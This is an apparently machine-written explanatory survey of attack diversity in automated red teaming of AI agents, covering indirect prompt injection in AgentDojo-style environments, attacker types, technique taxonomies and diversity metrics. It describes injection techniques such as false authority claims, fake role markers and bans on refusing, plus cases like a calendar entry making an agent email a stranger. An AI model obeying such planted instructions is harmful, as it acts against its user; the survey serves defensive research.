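# Attack diversity in automated red teaming of AI agents

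## Automated attackers and the argument for volume

In automated red teaming, one language model (the attacker model) writes attacks on another AI system (the target) so that the target's developer learns how it fails before an outsider does. People first did this work by hand and still do much of it, but their time is expensive, and automation takes less of it. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator, using a testing agent from the security firm Dreadnode, ran 674 attacks on a Meta model in roughly three hours.

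Attack diversity is the range of different methods in a batch of attacks. It differs from the number of attacks, because an attacker model can find a method that works and then use it hundreds of times. How much a developer learns from the extra attempts depends on whether they use new methods or repeat the same one.

### One episode

Most current work concerns agents. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model paired with tools that read or change things outside it, such as an inbox or a bank account. The model reasons in text, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer for the user.

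In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results all reach the model as a single run of text. Special markers show where each part came from, but nothing in the architecture keeps the parts separate. An instruction in a stranger's email can therefore affect the model much as the user's own request does.

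Testing whether an agent follows planted instructions requires a simulated environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four (an office workspace, a Slack team, a bank and a travel agency), each with dummy data and working tools. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and each attempt at a scenario is called an episode. The test software first writes the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. The agent then receives the user's task and starts calling tools, up to 18 times in the longest tasks. One of the tool results contains the planted text, which the agent may or may not act on. Afterward, a program inspects the environment to check whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether money was transferred or a message was sent.

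Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack a model judge too. But some criteria are hard to program. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, and used a language model to score the agent's final reply. Most scenarios also required that reply to hide the attack from the user.

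Hofer and colleagues give a harmless example. A user asks an assistant who else will be at a networking event on 26 May. The assistant checks the calendar, where the event's entry contains a planted instruction to email a friendly greeting to a stranger's address. The assistant, running on a small open model, sends the greeting. The user never asked for an email, and the same method could be used to plant a more harmful instruction.

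Two different injections achieved this. One posed as an urgent order from an administrator. The other surrounded the request with nearly meaningless strings of characters, which an optimisation program had found by trial against the model's internals. Both injections had the same goal and used the same channel, but they differed in technique, meaning the way the attack is constructed. Differences in technique matter most in what follows.

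An episode costs more than a chat prompt, mostly because the agent re-reads earlier rounds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that carry the full history of a run into every new round. If each round adds 500 tokens (the fragments of words that providers bill by), the tenth round reads 5,000 tokens and the ten rounds together read 27,500. In their data, an agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat.

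Coding is probably an extreme case. For planning tasks, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o used an average of 1,400 tokens (0.53 US cents) when prompted directly and 40,200 tokens (11.06 cents) in an agent loop. Raw token counts also somewhat overstate the cost, since providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal rate for context re-read from a cache, according to *Agentic-imodels* (2026). Still, an attacker that needs ten tries at a scenario has to pay for ten episodes.

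### Four kinds of attacker

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts the strongest recent attackers into three families: search loops, strategy libraries and models trained by reinforcement learning. Plain prompting is a fourth family, older and simpler than the others.

A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model that receives a description of the scenario and the goal, and writes an injection. To get more attacks, the tester samples again, and nothing carries over from one sample to the next. Even so, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted for a single attack, roughly matched human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition. Hofer and colleagues also observed that models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks.

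Search loops use failed attacks to improve later ones. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which Hofer and colleagues adapted, an attacker model writes several variants, a filter drops the off-topic ones, the target runs on the rest, and an evaluator model scores each result from 1 to 10. The attacker then revises its attacks using the scores. AutoDojo has less information because it receives only an injection's success rate. It keeps a leaderboard of past injections and has a model diagnose why they scored as they did, then write a new candidate. If the score stops improving, the program forces a change of strategy.

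Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, criticize search loops for usually starting from scratch on every scenario. Their system, PIMiner, stores what it learns in an initially empty library of strategies. Each strategy has a file containing a general template, some examples, the targets and tasks it suits, and the conditions under which it is known to fail. For a new scenario, one model picks a few relevant files and another refines an attack from them over about ten tries. A third model then reviews the results. A success may add an example to an existing strategy's file, widen that strategy's scope, or lead to a new file if no stored strategy explains it. Repeated failures narrow a strategy's scope.

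Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the attacker a reward of 1 when an injection achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. The attacker writes a group of *K* injections for the same scenario, and training makes the successful ones more likely relative to the failures. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and so nothing to learn. Where each injection succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of a useful group is

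1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*.

With groups of eight and a success rate of one in ten, 57% of groups are useful. At one in a thousand, 0.8% are, which is why training directly against a very robust target can fail to start. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by training against progressively harder targets.

A success-or-failure reward is the same whether a successful attack uses a new technique or repeats an old one, and trained attackers do tend to settle on a narrow range of techniques. The four kinds of attacker can also be combined. OpenAI's GPT-Red is trained by reinforcement learning, but it can also test drafts on the target and revise them within a single episode, as a search loop would.

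### What a success rate counts

An attacker's usual score is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@*k* is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once in *k* attempts. Usage varies, and Wallace and colleagues call an ASR@*k*-type figure "ASR", so it's worth checking the definitions before comparing two numbers.

Yin and colleagues' best attacker made ten attempts at each of 560 scenarios against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. It succeeded in 18.3% of attempts (ASR) and at least once in 45.0% of scenarios (ASR@10), which is about 1,025 successful injections across 252 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same independent 18.3% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in around 87% of scenarios. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain scenarios.

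Neither figure shows how many techniques produced the thousand successes, which could all have come from one. Suppose two attackers each make 20 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and there is a fixed list of 20 techniques. Attacker A makes a false claim of authority every time and varies only the wording. Attacker B tries each technique once per scenario. The false claim of authority works for B in 50 scenarios, and seven other techniques produce another 150 successes in total.

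| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successes | 1,000 | 200 |
| ASR | 50% | 10% |
| Techniques with at least one success | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Successes left once the target resists false authority | 0 | 150 |

A's ASR is five times B's, but B's technique coverage, the share of listed techniques with at least one success, is eight times A's. Because A succeeded with only one technique, a developer who fixes everything it found has fixed only one weakness.

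### An early case

This divergence has existed since the method was introduced. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to flag offensive replies. Simple prompting produced half a million questions without anyone having to write them by hand, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

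They then tried to raise the hit rate by showing the attacker examples of successful questions, by training it on them, and finally by reinforcement learning. They expected reinforcement learning to make the attacker repeat a single high-scoring question, so they added a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Later papers use the terms mode collapse and strategy collapse for an attacker's output concentrating on one or a few techniques.

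Perez and colleagues also made an early case for volume. Because a language model's biases make some kinds of question rare, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions to improve the chance of covering every kind. If a kind of attack makes up one in 100,000 of an attacker's output, 500,000 independent samples will include it at least once with a probability of more than 99%. But taking more samples doesn't help if training has reduced that share to zero.

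They were also careful about inferring safety, writing that when no test case causes harm, this is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". That distribution is narrow if the attacker mostly asks about invisibility.

### The argument in four premises

Developers have since put much more weight on automated attacks. Wallace and colleagues argue that trained attackers can supply adversarial data "at the scale, diversity, and quality required for effective robustness training". Scale and diversity are different things, and it takes an argument to get from one to the other. Spelled out, it has four premises:

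1. Episodes are cheap to generate and run.
2. More episodes bring more different attacks.
3. The differences that get counted matter to a defence.
4. The attacks found represent those that real attackers would use.

The argument for volume concludes that a developer who runs enough episodes will have seen most of the ways an agent can fail, and can trust a low attack success rate. Any of the argument's premises can be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

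Whether automated attacks are cheap depends mostly on which costs are counted. The relevant figure is the full cost of a valid attempt, including the cost of training the attacker. Low prices and high throughput support the premise that automated attacks are cheap. Longer agent tasks, refusals by the attacker model, and attacks that testers must discard because they edit something no outsider could reach all weaken it. Training can account for most of the cost. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with compute on the scale of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

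One way to test whether more episodes bring more different attacks is to fix a list of techniques, run the attacker, and track how many of the techniques have succeeded as the number of attempts grows. A total that keeps rising supports the premise, while one that levels off as successes pile up is evidence against it. The "invisible" questions suggest that this levelling off can happen. The answer may well differ between the four kinds of attacker.

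The differences between two sets of attacks matter if a target trained on one set still falls to the other. If the same fix stops both, they were the same attack worded differently. The result also depends on the defence. Ma and colleagues found that a filter called PIGuard blocked all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on one agent but let 28.0% of attacks succeed after AutoDojo had optimised new injections against it. New wording might get past a filter that reacts to surface features but make no difference to a model that has learned to ignore instructions in tool results.

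Testing the premise about real attackers requires comparing attacker models with people, whether in competitions or in actual incidents. Shared techniques would support the premise, and techniques that people use but the models never produce would count against it. Test conditions make the comparison harder. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants saw the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The organisers treat their results as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen. Damianakis and Psounis likewise say that their setting favours the attacker, and that their results don't bound what attackers outside its scope could do. Extra knowledge makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but it doesn't by itself widen the range of methods an attacker tries. A co-author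 of Dreadnode's 674-attack study told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better on novel exploit chains and on attack surfaces with little history, but no formal comparison with expert human testers had been done.

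## What counts as a different attack, and how diversity is measured

Every premise in the argument for volume, except the claim that episodes cost little to run, depends on deciding when two attacks are different. Attacks can differ in at least six ways, and an attacker may constantly vary one while repeating itself in the others.

### Six levels of difference

In the planted calendar entry described earlier, a supposed administrator urgently orders the assistant to email a greeting to a stranger. An attacker who swaps some words for synonyms changes only the wording. Recasting the order as part of an invoice dispute changes the meaning (what the text is about), but the order still relies on the administrator's supposed authority. Replacing the administrator with a fake error message from the calendar software changes the technique.

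The other three levels concern what surrounds the text. The attacker could put the same order on a web page instead of in a calendar entry, which changes the injection channel, or order a bank transfer instead of a greeting, which changes the consequence. The agent could also reach the same consequence by different paths through its tools. For example, it might send the email immediately, or save the stranger's address to long-term memory and send the email during a later task.

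These levels are partly independent. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while building the attack the same way. Conversely, moving a claim of authority out of a sentence and into a fake system marker changes only a few characters but produces a different technique.

The level at which to count attacks as different depends on the fix a developer is considering. A filter that matches known phrases targets wording. Training a model to disregard unverified claims of authority targets a technique, scanning calendar entries protects a channel, and asking the user to confirm every payment limits a consequence. A set of attacks that is diverse enough to test one of these fixes can be useless for testing another.

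### PIAtlas, a list of techniques

Comparing attackers by technique requires a shared list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and found that most sorted attacks by something other than technique, such as the attacker's goal or the channel, or mixed several principles. Of the 1,488 categories in these schemes, 709 had nothing to do with how the attack text is built.

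The PIAtlas taxonomy labels injections but leaves out the goal, the delivery (how the text reaches the model) and the search method. An injection therefore gets the same labels whether a person or a trained attacker model wrote it.

Damianakis and Psounis derived their classes of technique by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions: working out what the text says, determining where it came from, ranking it against other instructions, assessing any reasons offered for obeying, taking account of the situation, and choosing a form for the answer. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class of technique. They present this as a simplified account of behaviour and do not claim that the network's computation has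 six such stages.

| Class | Part of the text that changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 | Plain command, overriding earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | 14 | Fake role markers, counterfeit tool results |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | 8 | 29 | Encoding, switching language |
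| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 | Claims of authority, urgency, social proof |
| Scenario framing | The situation | 4 | 13 | Personas, simulations, fiction |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 18 | Forced openings, bans on refusing |

That makes 34 techniques. A sub-technique is a recognisable form of a technique. For example, a fake error message is one form of counterfeit tool result. The published list has 131 sub-techniques, but the table adds up to 132 because it follows the copy used in AUTOPI. Damianakis and Psounis added a sub-technique to that copy under the only technique that had none, the nearly meaningless strings that optimisation programs find.

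Annotators classify hard cases by which part of the text the words change. Claiming authority through a fake system marker is structural spoofing, while making the same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering. Giving the model a role is scenario framing, but a person claiming a role is social engineering. Arguing a model out of refusing is also social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. They apply these rules to short stretches of text, so one injection can have several labels.

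Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and found instruction manipulation in 99.2% of them, since every injection has to give an instruction somehow. Its presence is therefore almost useless for determining how two attackers differ.

They don't regard the six classes as final. They would add a seventh for attacks that work through a part of the text that none of the six covers, if the new kind recurs in at least three independent sources and calls for its own kind of defence. So far, none of the categories in the 44 earlier schemes has needed a seventh class. This is reasonable but not strong evidence of completeness, because they matched the categories to the classes themselves and the earlier schemes contain only attacks that somebody had already noticed.

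### ASPIRE's triple

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts vulnerabilities instead of techniques. ASPIRE, a system by researchers at Google and Michigan State University, chooses its own goals and channels for each agent it tests. Each test starts with three elements: a consequence (such as an unauthorised transfer), an injection method (roughly a technique), and an environment (the place that holds the planted text, such as an email body or an attachment). A separate component then writes the injection and a harmless user request that should lead the agent to it.

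A triple counts as one unique vulnerability once at least one test of it succeeds. A test succeeds only if rule-based checks confirm the consequence and the record of the episode links that consequence to the injected text.

ASPIRE also tracks the route an attack takes through the agent's tools. It keeps a graph of possible routes, each of which starts at an environment, passes through the tool that reads it and then the agent's planning, and ends at a tool that acts. In an example from He and colleagues, text planted in a calendar reached the agent in all four tests, and in two of them the agent went on to use its email tool. A confirmation step had blocked another route, and ASPIRE had not yet tried a route into the agent's memory. The report on each vulnerability includes these routes, but they aren't part of the triple, so two attacks with the same consequence, method and environment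 count as one even if their routes differ.

The triple captures differences that PIAtlas leaves out. In one Slack test, ASPIRE put its text in the title of a channel that contained no messages. The agent took outsiders' email addresses from the title and invited those people into the workspace. Using a channel title can make a new vulnerability in ASPIRE, but PIAtlas treats it as delivery, which adds no technique.

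Counting triples can overstate the variety of an attacker's methods, because one method that works in five environments and produces four consequences in each counts as twenty unique vulnerabilities. The count is also hard to compare between attackers, because ASPIRE draws its methods partly from common tactics and partly from strategies it generates for the particular agent.

### Three hard cases

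PIAtlas puts ten wordings of the same false claim of authority under one technique, and ASPIRE would count them as one vulnerability if the channel and consequence stayed the same. The nine extra wordings help estimate how reliably the technique works, but they don't reveal a second weakness. However, PIAtlas also has an obfuscation technique called rewording, for instructions that keep their meaning but are no longer stated plainly, so a sufficiently strange paraphrase would get a second label.

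Now suppose the attacker uses the same claim once to get a greeting sent and once to get money transferred. PIAtlas still counts one technique, but ASPIRE counts two vulnerabilities. Both counts are useful to a developer, who has to train the model to resist one technique and protect two actions until the training works.

Attacks that combine techniques are the hardest to classify, and most attacks do combine them. The median template in the PIAtlas sample draws on two classes and three techniques. AgentDojo's standard injection belongs to three classes because it is wrapped in a tag that presents it as a notice to the model, is worded as if the user wrote it, and adds a step to the user's task.

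The labels record which techniques an attack contains, but not which ones made it succeed. If the tag alone would have worked, the other techniques are still credited with the success. A tester could find out by removing one technique at a time and rerunning the episode, but this multiplies the number of episodes.

### Counting over a list of techniques

Suppose two attackers, X and Y, each have 100 successful injections, and each injection uses exactly one of five techniques. X's successes are split 90, 5, 5, 0 and 0 among the techniques, while Y has 20 successes with each.

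The simplest measure is technique coverage, the share of listed techniques with at least one success. X covers three of five and Y covers all five. Coverage doesn't depend on how the successes are spread, so X would have the same score if its successes were split evenly among its three techniques.

Normalised Shannon entropy does depend on the spread. Write *p*ₖ for the share of successes that use technique *k*, and *K* for the number of techniques in the list. Then

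*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, and *H*norm = *H* / ln *K*,

where a technique with no successes adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if all successes use one technique and 1 if they are evenly spread over the whole list. For X, *H* is 0.394 and ln 5 is 1.609, which gives about 0.25. Y scores 1.

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy *H* gives the effective number of techniques, which is the number of equally common techniques that would have the same entropy. X has about 1.5 effective techniques and Y has 5.

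The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two successes picked at random use different techniques:

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ².

For X this is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or 0.185. For Y it is 0.8, the highest value possible with five techniques. He and colleagues also give a version that corrects for small samples by never pairing a success with itself. Here it changes the values only slightly, to 0.187 and 0.808.

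All of these formulas assume one technique per attack. Jaccard distance handles combinations by comparing the sets of techniques, *A* and *B*, that two attacks carry:

*J* = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If one attack combines a claim of authority with a fake error message, and another combines a claim of authority with urgency, they share one of the three techniques used between them, so their distance is 2/3. The mean distance over all pairs of successful attacks is 0 when they all use the same set of techniques and 1 when no two share a technique. If each attack uses only one technique, every pair is at distance 0 or 1, and the mean equals the corrected Gini-Simpson index.

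| Measure | X (90/5/5/0/0) | Y (20 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique coverage | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Normalised Shannon entropy | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Effective number of techniques | 1.5 | 5 |
| Mean Jaccard distance | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Coverage is more sensitive than the other measures to a couple of lucky successes. If X's counts were 88, 5, 5, 1 and 1, its coverage would jump from three techniques to all five, but its normalised entropy would rise only to 0.31, its Gini-Simpson index to 0.22, and its effective number of techniques to 1.7. Coverage suits a developer who wants to know whether a technique can work at all, because one success proves that it can. The other measures are more informative for a developer who plans to train a model on the attacks, since 88% of the training examples would still be the same kind of attack.

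The score also depends on which successes are counted. He and colleagues compute entropy over unique vulnerabilities, not all successful tests, so repeated success with one triple doesn't lower the score. Suppose each of X's three techniques always produced the same consequence in the same environment. X would then have three unique vulnerabilities, one per technique, and its normalised entropy would be 0.68 instead of 0.25, because the 90 repetitions would count as one vulnerability.

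### Comparing the texts directly

Labelling thousands of attacks by technique takes work, and a tester may not have a list of techniques to use. Self-BLEU, mean cosine distance and the Vendi score measure diversity from the attack texts alone.

Self-BLEU measures repeated phrasing. It's based on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how much of a text's phrasing also occurs in a set of reference texts:

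BLEU = *b* · exp( ¼ Σ ln *q*ₙ ), summed over *n* = 1 to 4.

Here *q*ₙ is the share of the text's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the references, with a limit on credit for repeating the same sequence, and *b* is a penalty for texts shorter than their references. A tester computes self-BLEU by scoring each attack with all the other attacks as references and averaging the scores. Unlike the other measures, self-BLEU is high when diversity is low, and it reaches 1 if every attack has an exact duplicate.

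That makes Self-BLEU a poor guide to technique. If X and Y each had one fixed text per technique, every attack would have an identical copy in its batch, so both batches would score exactly 1. Y would appear as repetitive as X even though it uses five techniques equally often. Conversely, an attacker that paraphrases one technique thoroughly can get a low score.

Embeddings are meant to get past wording. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. With vectors *x*ᵢ scaled to length 1, the mean pairwise cosine distance of *n* attacks is

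*d* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ (1 − *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ), summed over all pairs.

It is 0 if all the vectors are the same and 1 if they are all at right angles.

The Vendi score uses the same vectors but gives an effective number of distinct attacks. The tester puts the similarities *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ into an *n*-by-*n* table, divides it by *n*, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how much of the batch's variation lies along each independent direction. Then

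*V* = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ ).

This uses the same formula as the effective number of techniques, with eigenvalues in place of shares. It ranges from 1 for identical texts to *n* for *n* texts with nothing in common.

An ideal encoder for this purpose would give attacks that use the same technique identical vectors and place the vectors of different techniques at right angles. X would then have a Vendi score of 1.5 and a mean cosine distance of 0.19, and Y would have 5 and 0.81, matching the measures based on labels. The scores become less reliable the further a real encoder is from this ideal.

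### What embedding distance picks up

Embedding-based measures of attack diversity fall quite far short, because embeddings mostly reflect what an attack asks for. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations designed to get a chatbot to produce content it was trained to refuse. For 50 harmful goals, they collected prompts built with strategies from two published lists, then used two encoders to measure the similarity between pairs of prompts.

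With one combination of list and encoder, prompts that shared both goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. Across all four combinations, changing the goal lowered the average similarity by 0.28 to 0.37, and changing the strategy lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13. An attacker that applies one strategy to many goals can therefore appear more diverse than one that applies many strategies to a single goal.

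Song and colleagues correct for this by erasing the goal from the embeddings with a transformation called LEACE, which alters the vectors so that no linear classifier can predict an attack's goal from them. They tested an attacker called ADV-LLM on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Its attacks had a mean distance of 0.305 when pooled across goals but 0.004 after erasure, so nearly all of their apparent variety came from the requests it had been given.

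The correction also changes which attacker ranks first. Before erasure, CoFiBreak's own attacker scored 0.372, below several others, including Crescendo (0.408). After erasure, it ranked first at 0.363. Erasing the goal is well motivated, but the training of CoFiBreak's attacker rewards distance measured after erasure, so its high score on that measure partly reflects its training. Song and colleagues therefore had reason to count strategies separately, and they did so with a list of 397 strategies that was not used in the training.

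In AUTOPI, Damianakis and Psounis deal with the same problem by replacing the attacker's request, and the names, addresses and account numbers that belong to it, with placeholders before they compute anything. They also instruct the encoder to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic, and repeat the calculation with another encoder that has no such instruction.

Masking the goal helps, but the wording around it remains. The PIAtlas study tested how much this matters by removing the attackers' requests from the benchmark templates, clustering the remaining text by embedding, and comparing the clusters with the technique labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.36 with a plain encoder and 0.51 when the same encoder was instructed to represent how the templates were constructed. Even then, templates from different benchmarks with identical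 sets of techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs. Each benchmark's house style affected the clusters more than the techniques did. Attackers can also deliberately increase the embedding distances between attacks by adding irrelevant prefixes or changing capitalisation.

Padding can also distort measures of word overlap. If two 20-word injections share no words, adding the same 180-word paragraph to both makes 90% of their words match, although the techniques haven't changed. Adding different padding to two near-copies would make them look less alike. Padding probably affects embeddings in a similar way, because an embedding represents the whole text with one vector.

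In the AUTOPI comparison, the median successful injection was 31 words long for AUTOPI's sweep through the taxonomy and 219 for Yin and colleagues' trained attacker. Damianakis and Psounis equalise the number of injections and mask their goals but don't equalise their length, so some of the difference in embedding diversity may be due to length.

### Sample size

Coverage can only grow as successes accumulate. If successes are independent draws, the expected number of techniques among *n* of them is

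Σ (1 − (1 − *p*ₖ)^*n*).

If X broke 100 scenarios and Y broke 4, each would have found about 3.0 techniques on average, so a bare count of techniques would make them look equally diverse. After 10 successes each, X would have found an average of 1.8 techniques and Y 4.5.

Damianakis and Psounis compare AUTOPI with other attackers at an equal sample size. They collect the first successful injection from every scenario that each attacker broke, and use the size of the smallest attacker's set as the sample size. In the main comparison, on AgentDojo with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, this was 98 successes. They then draw samples of that size from every attacker's set up to 5,000 times and average the number of techniques. This reduces AUTOPI's lead over the next-best attacker from 9 techniques (31 against 22) to 2.5 (22.9 against 20.4). Song and colleagues use a similar method called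 rarefaction, which ecologists developed to compare counts of species. They shuffle each attacker's successes 80 times and plot the average number of strategies as the successes accumulate.

The Vendi score also rises with the number of attacks. So does self-BLEU, because each text has more references to match. Mean cosine distance and mean Jaccard distance do not inherently rise as attacks are added.

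Even when attackers are compared on equal numbers of successes, counting distinct techniques favors those that combine more techniques in each injection. On a small benchmark drawn from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the comparison had only eight successes per attacker. PIMiner's injections used about five techniques each and AUTOPI's fewer than two, so PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AUTOPI 8.8. By Jaccard distance, AUTOPI was more diverse, at 0.90 to PIMiner's 0.75, partly because small sets have less chance to overlap. The two measures have opposite biases here, which is a good reason to report both.

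### Who assigns the labels

AUTOPI asks its attacker model for a specific sub-technique each time, but the model does not always use it. Of 132 labelled scenarios that AUTOPI's sweep broke, 97 had a successful injection that contained the requested sub-technique, and 103 had one that contained at least the broader technique it belongs to. Crediting the model with the requested sub-technique would therefore have been wrong in more than a quarter of these scenarios.

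Damianakis and Psounis therefore label every attacker's injections from the text alone. They give each text to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in three separate calls, with the definitions of all the sub-techniques but no information about the attacker, the scenario or the intended technique. In each call, the model must list every sub-technique present in the text and quote the words that show it. A label normally counts if at least two of the three calls agree.

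Agreement is higher for broad categories than for narrow ones. The average overlap between the sets of labels was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques. In one odd result, AutoDojo's four successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 all used the same text, the attacker's request with nothing added. All three calls labelled it a plain command but disagreed on which kind. The results for this target counted only labels that all three calls agreed on, so AutoDojo was credited with one technique and no sub-techniques.

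Three calls to one model can all make the same mistake when three people might not. The same model produced the PIAtlas labels, and the first author checked them by labelling a sample of 300 texts. The two sets of labels matched closely (0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect), but a single annotator's labels can't show how often two people would disagree. The provider's safety filter also blocked about 5% of the calls in the AUTOPI study. The blocked calls were unevenly spread and removed a tenth of PIMiner's broken scenarios in the main comparison, so PIMiner's coverage may be slightly understated.

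The two papers have the same two authors, Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis of the University of Southern California. They designed the list, built an attacker that works through it item by item, and scored that attacker and its rivals by how much of the list they covered. They recognise the risk of circularity, which is why they used equal samples and embedding measures, which need no taxonomy. The embedding results were less favourable to AUTOPI than the technique counts. Over all scenarios, AUTOPI roughly tied with PIMiner with one encoder and scored lower with the other, but it scored higher with both on the scenarios that the benchmark's own fixed attack didn't break. Scoring the same injections with a list that somebody else wrote, as Song and colleagues did for their attacker, would be a more direct test.

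### How fine the list is, and what it leaves out

Splitting categories makes an attacker look more diverse without changing any of its attacks. Suppose each technique in the worked example has five sub-techniques, and X's 90 uses of its most-used technique are spread evenly across them, perhaps by claiming to be five different kinds of official. Its other two techniques each use only one sub-technique. X's effective number rises from 1.5 techniques to 6.3 sub-techniques, and its normalised entropy rises from 0.25 to 0.57. But the fraction of categories it covers falls from three of five to seven of 25.

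A list of attack categories can also be too coarse to distinguish attackers. Against Qwen3.6-35B, three of the four adaptive attackers in the AUTOPI study succeeded with all six classes, so their class counts were identical. Damianakis and Psounis report classes, techniques and sub-techniques side by side. Normalised entropy has a related weakness, because it depends on how many unused categories the list contains. X's value of 0.25 would rise to 0.36 if the list contained only the three techniques X used, and fall to 0.11 if it contained 34.

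A score of this kind can't count an attack that the list omits. Damianakis and Psounis applied PIAtlas to thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that in many of them the trick was in the delivery, such as hiding text in a web page's source code, where human readers wouldn't see it. PIAtlas may classify such an attack as a plain command, the same label it gives the crudest attempt, so an attacker that explored a dozen ways of hiding text would get credit for only one technique.

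An attack can go untested even when its technique is on the list. PIAtlas includes the nearly meaningless strings that optimisation programs produce, but AUTOPI doesn't run such a program and instead has a language model write similar-looking text. If those imitations fail, the technique counts as not covered, but the target may still be vulnerable to strings produced by optimisation.

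## Why training narrows an attacker

Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an early attacker, which kept generating questions about invisibility. Newer attackers trained in similar ways also come to produce a narrow range of attacks, mostly because of what the training rewards.

### Rewarding only success

Suppose an attacker chooses among a few styles of attack. Style *a* succeeds with probability *r*(*a*), and the attacker uses it with probability π(*a*). The attacker's expected success is

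Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*),

which is a weighted average of the styles' success rates. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the attacker does best by always using its best style. If one style works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, an even mix succeeds 55% of the time, and each use of the weaker style costs ten percentage points. The weaker style may expose a flaw that the developer knows nothing about, but the objective gives no credit for that.

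Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, as Perez and colleagues did. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained attacker uses every style as often as the starting model did. If π₀(*a*) is the starting probability of a style and β is the weight of the penalty, the attacker now maximises

Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) − β Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)).

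At the optimum, moving a little probability from one style to another gains nothing, so *r*(*a*) − β ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) must have the same value for every style. Rearranging gives

π*(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the full derivation. The formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

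Suppose the 60% and 50% styles start out equally likely. At the optimum, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, these odds are *e*, or about 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.005, they are *e*²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. Both values of β come from experiments described below. At the lower value, the starting point hardly matters, since the better style would still be favoured by 485,000 to 1 if it had started out a thousand times rarer than the other.

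*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of penalty leaves every option with some probability, and concludes that it prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a style with a probability of one in 485 million won't turn up in any batch of attacks a developer could afford to run. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description, in which maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only counteracts it, so the penalty works only if someone tunes it carefully.

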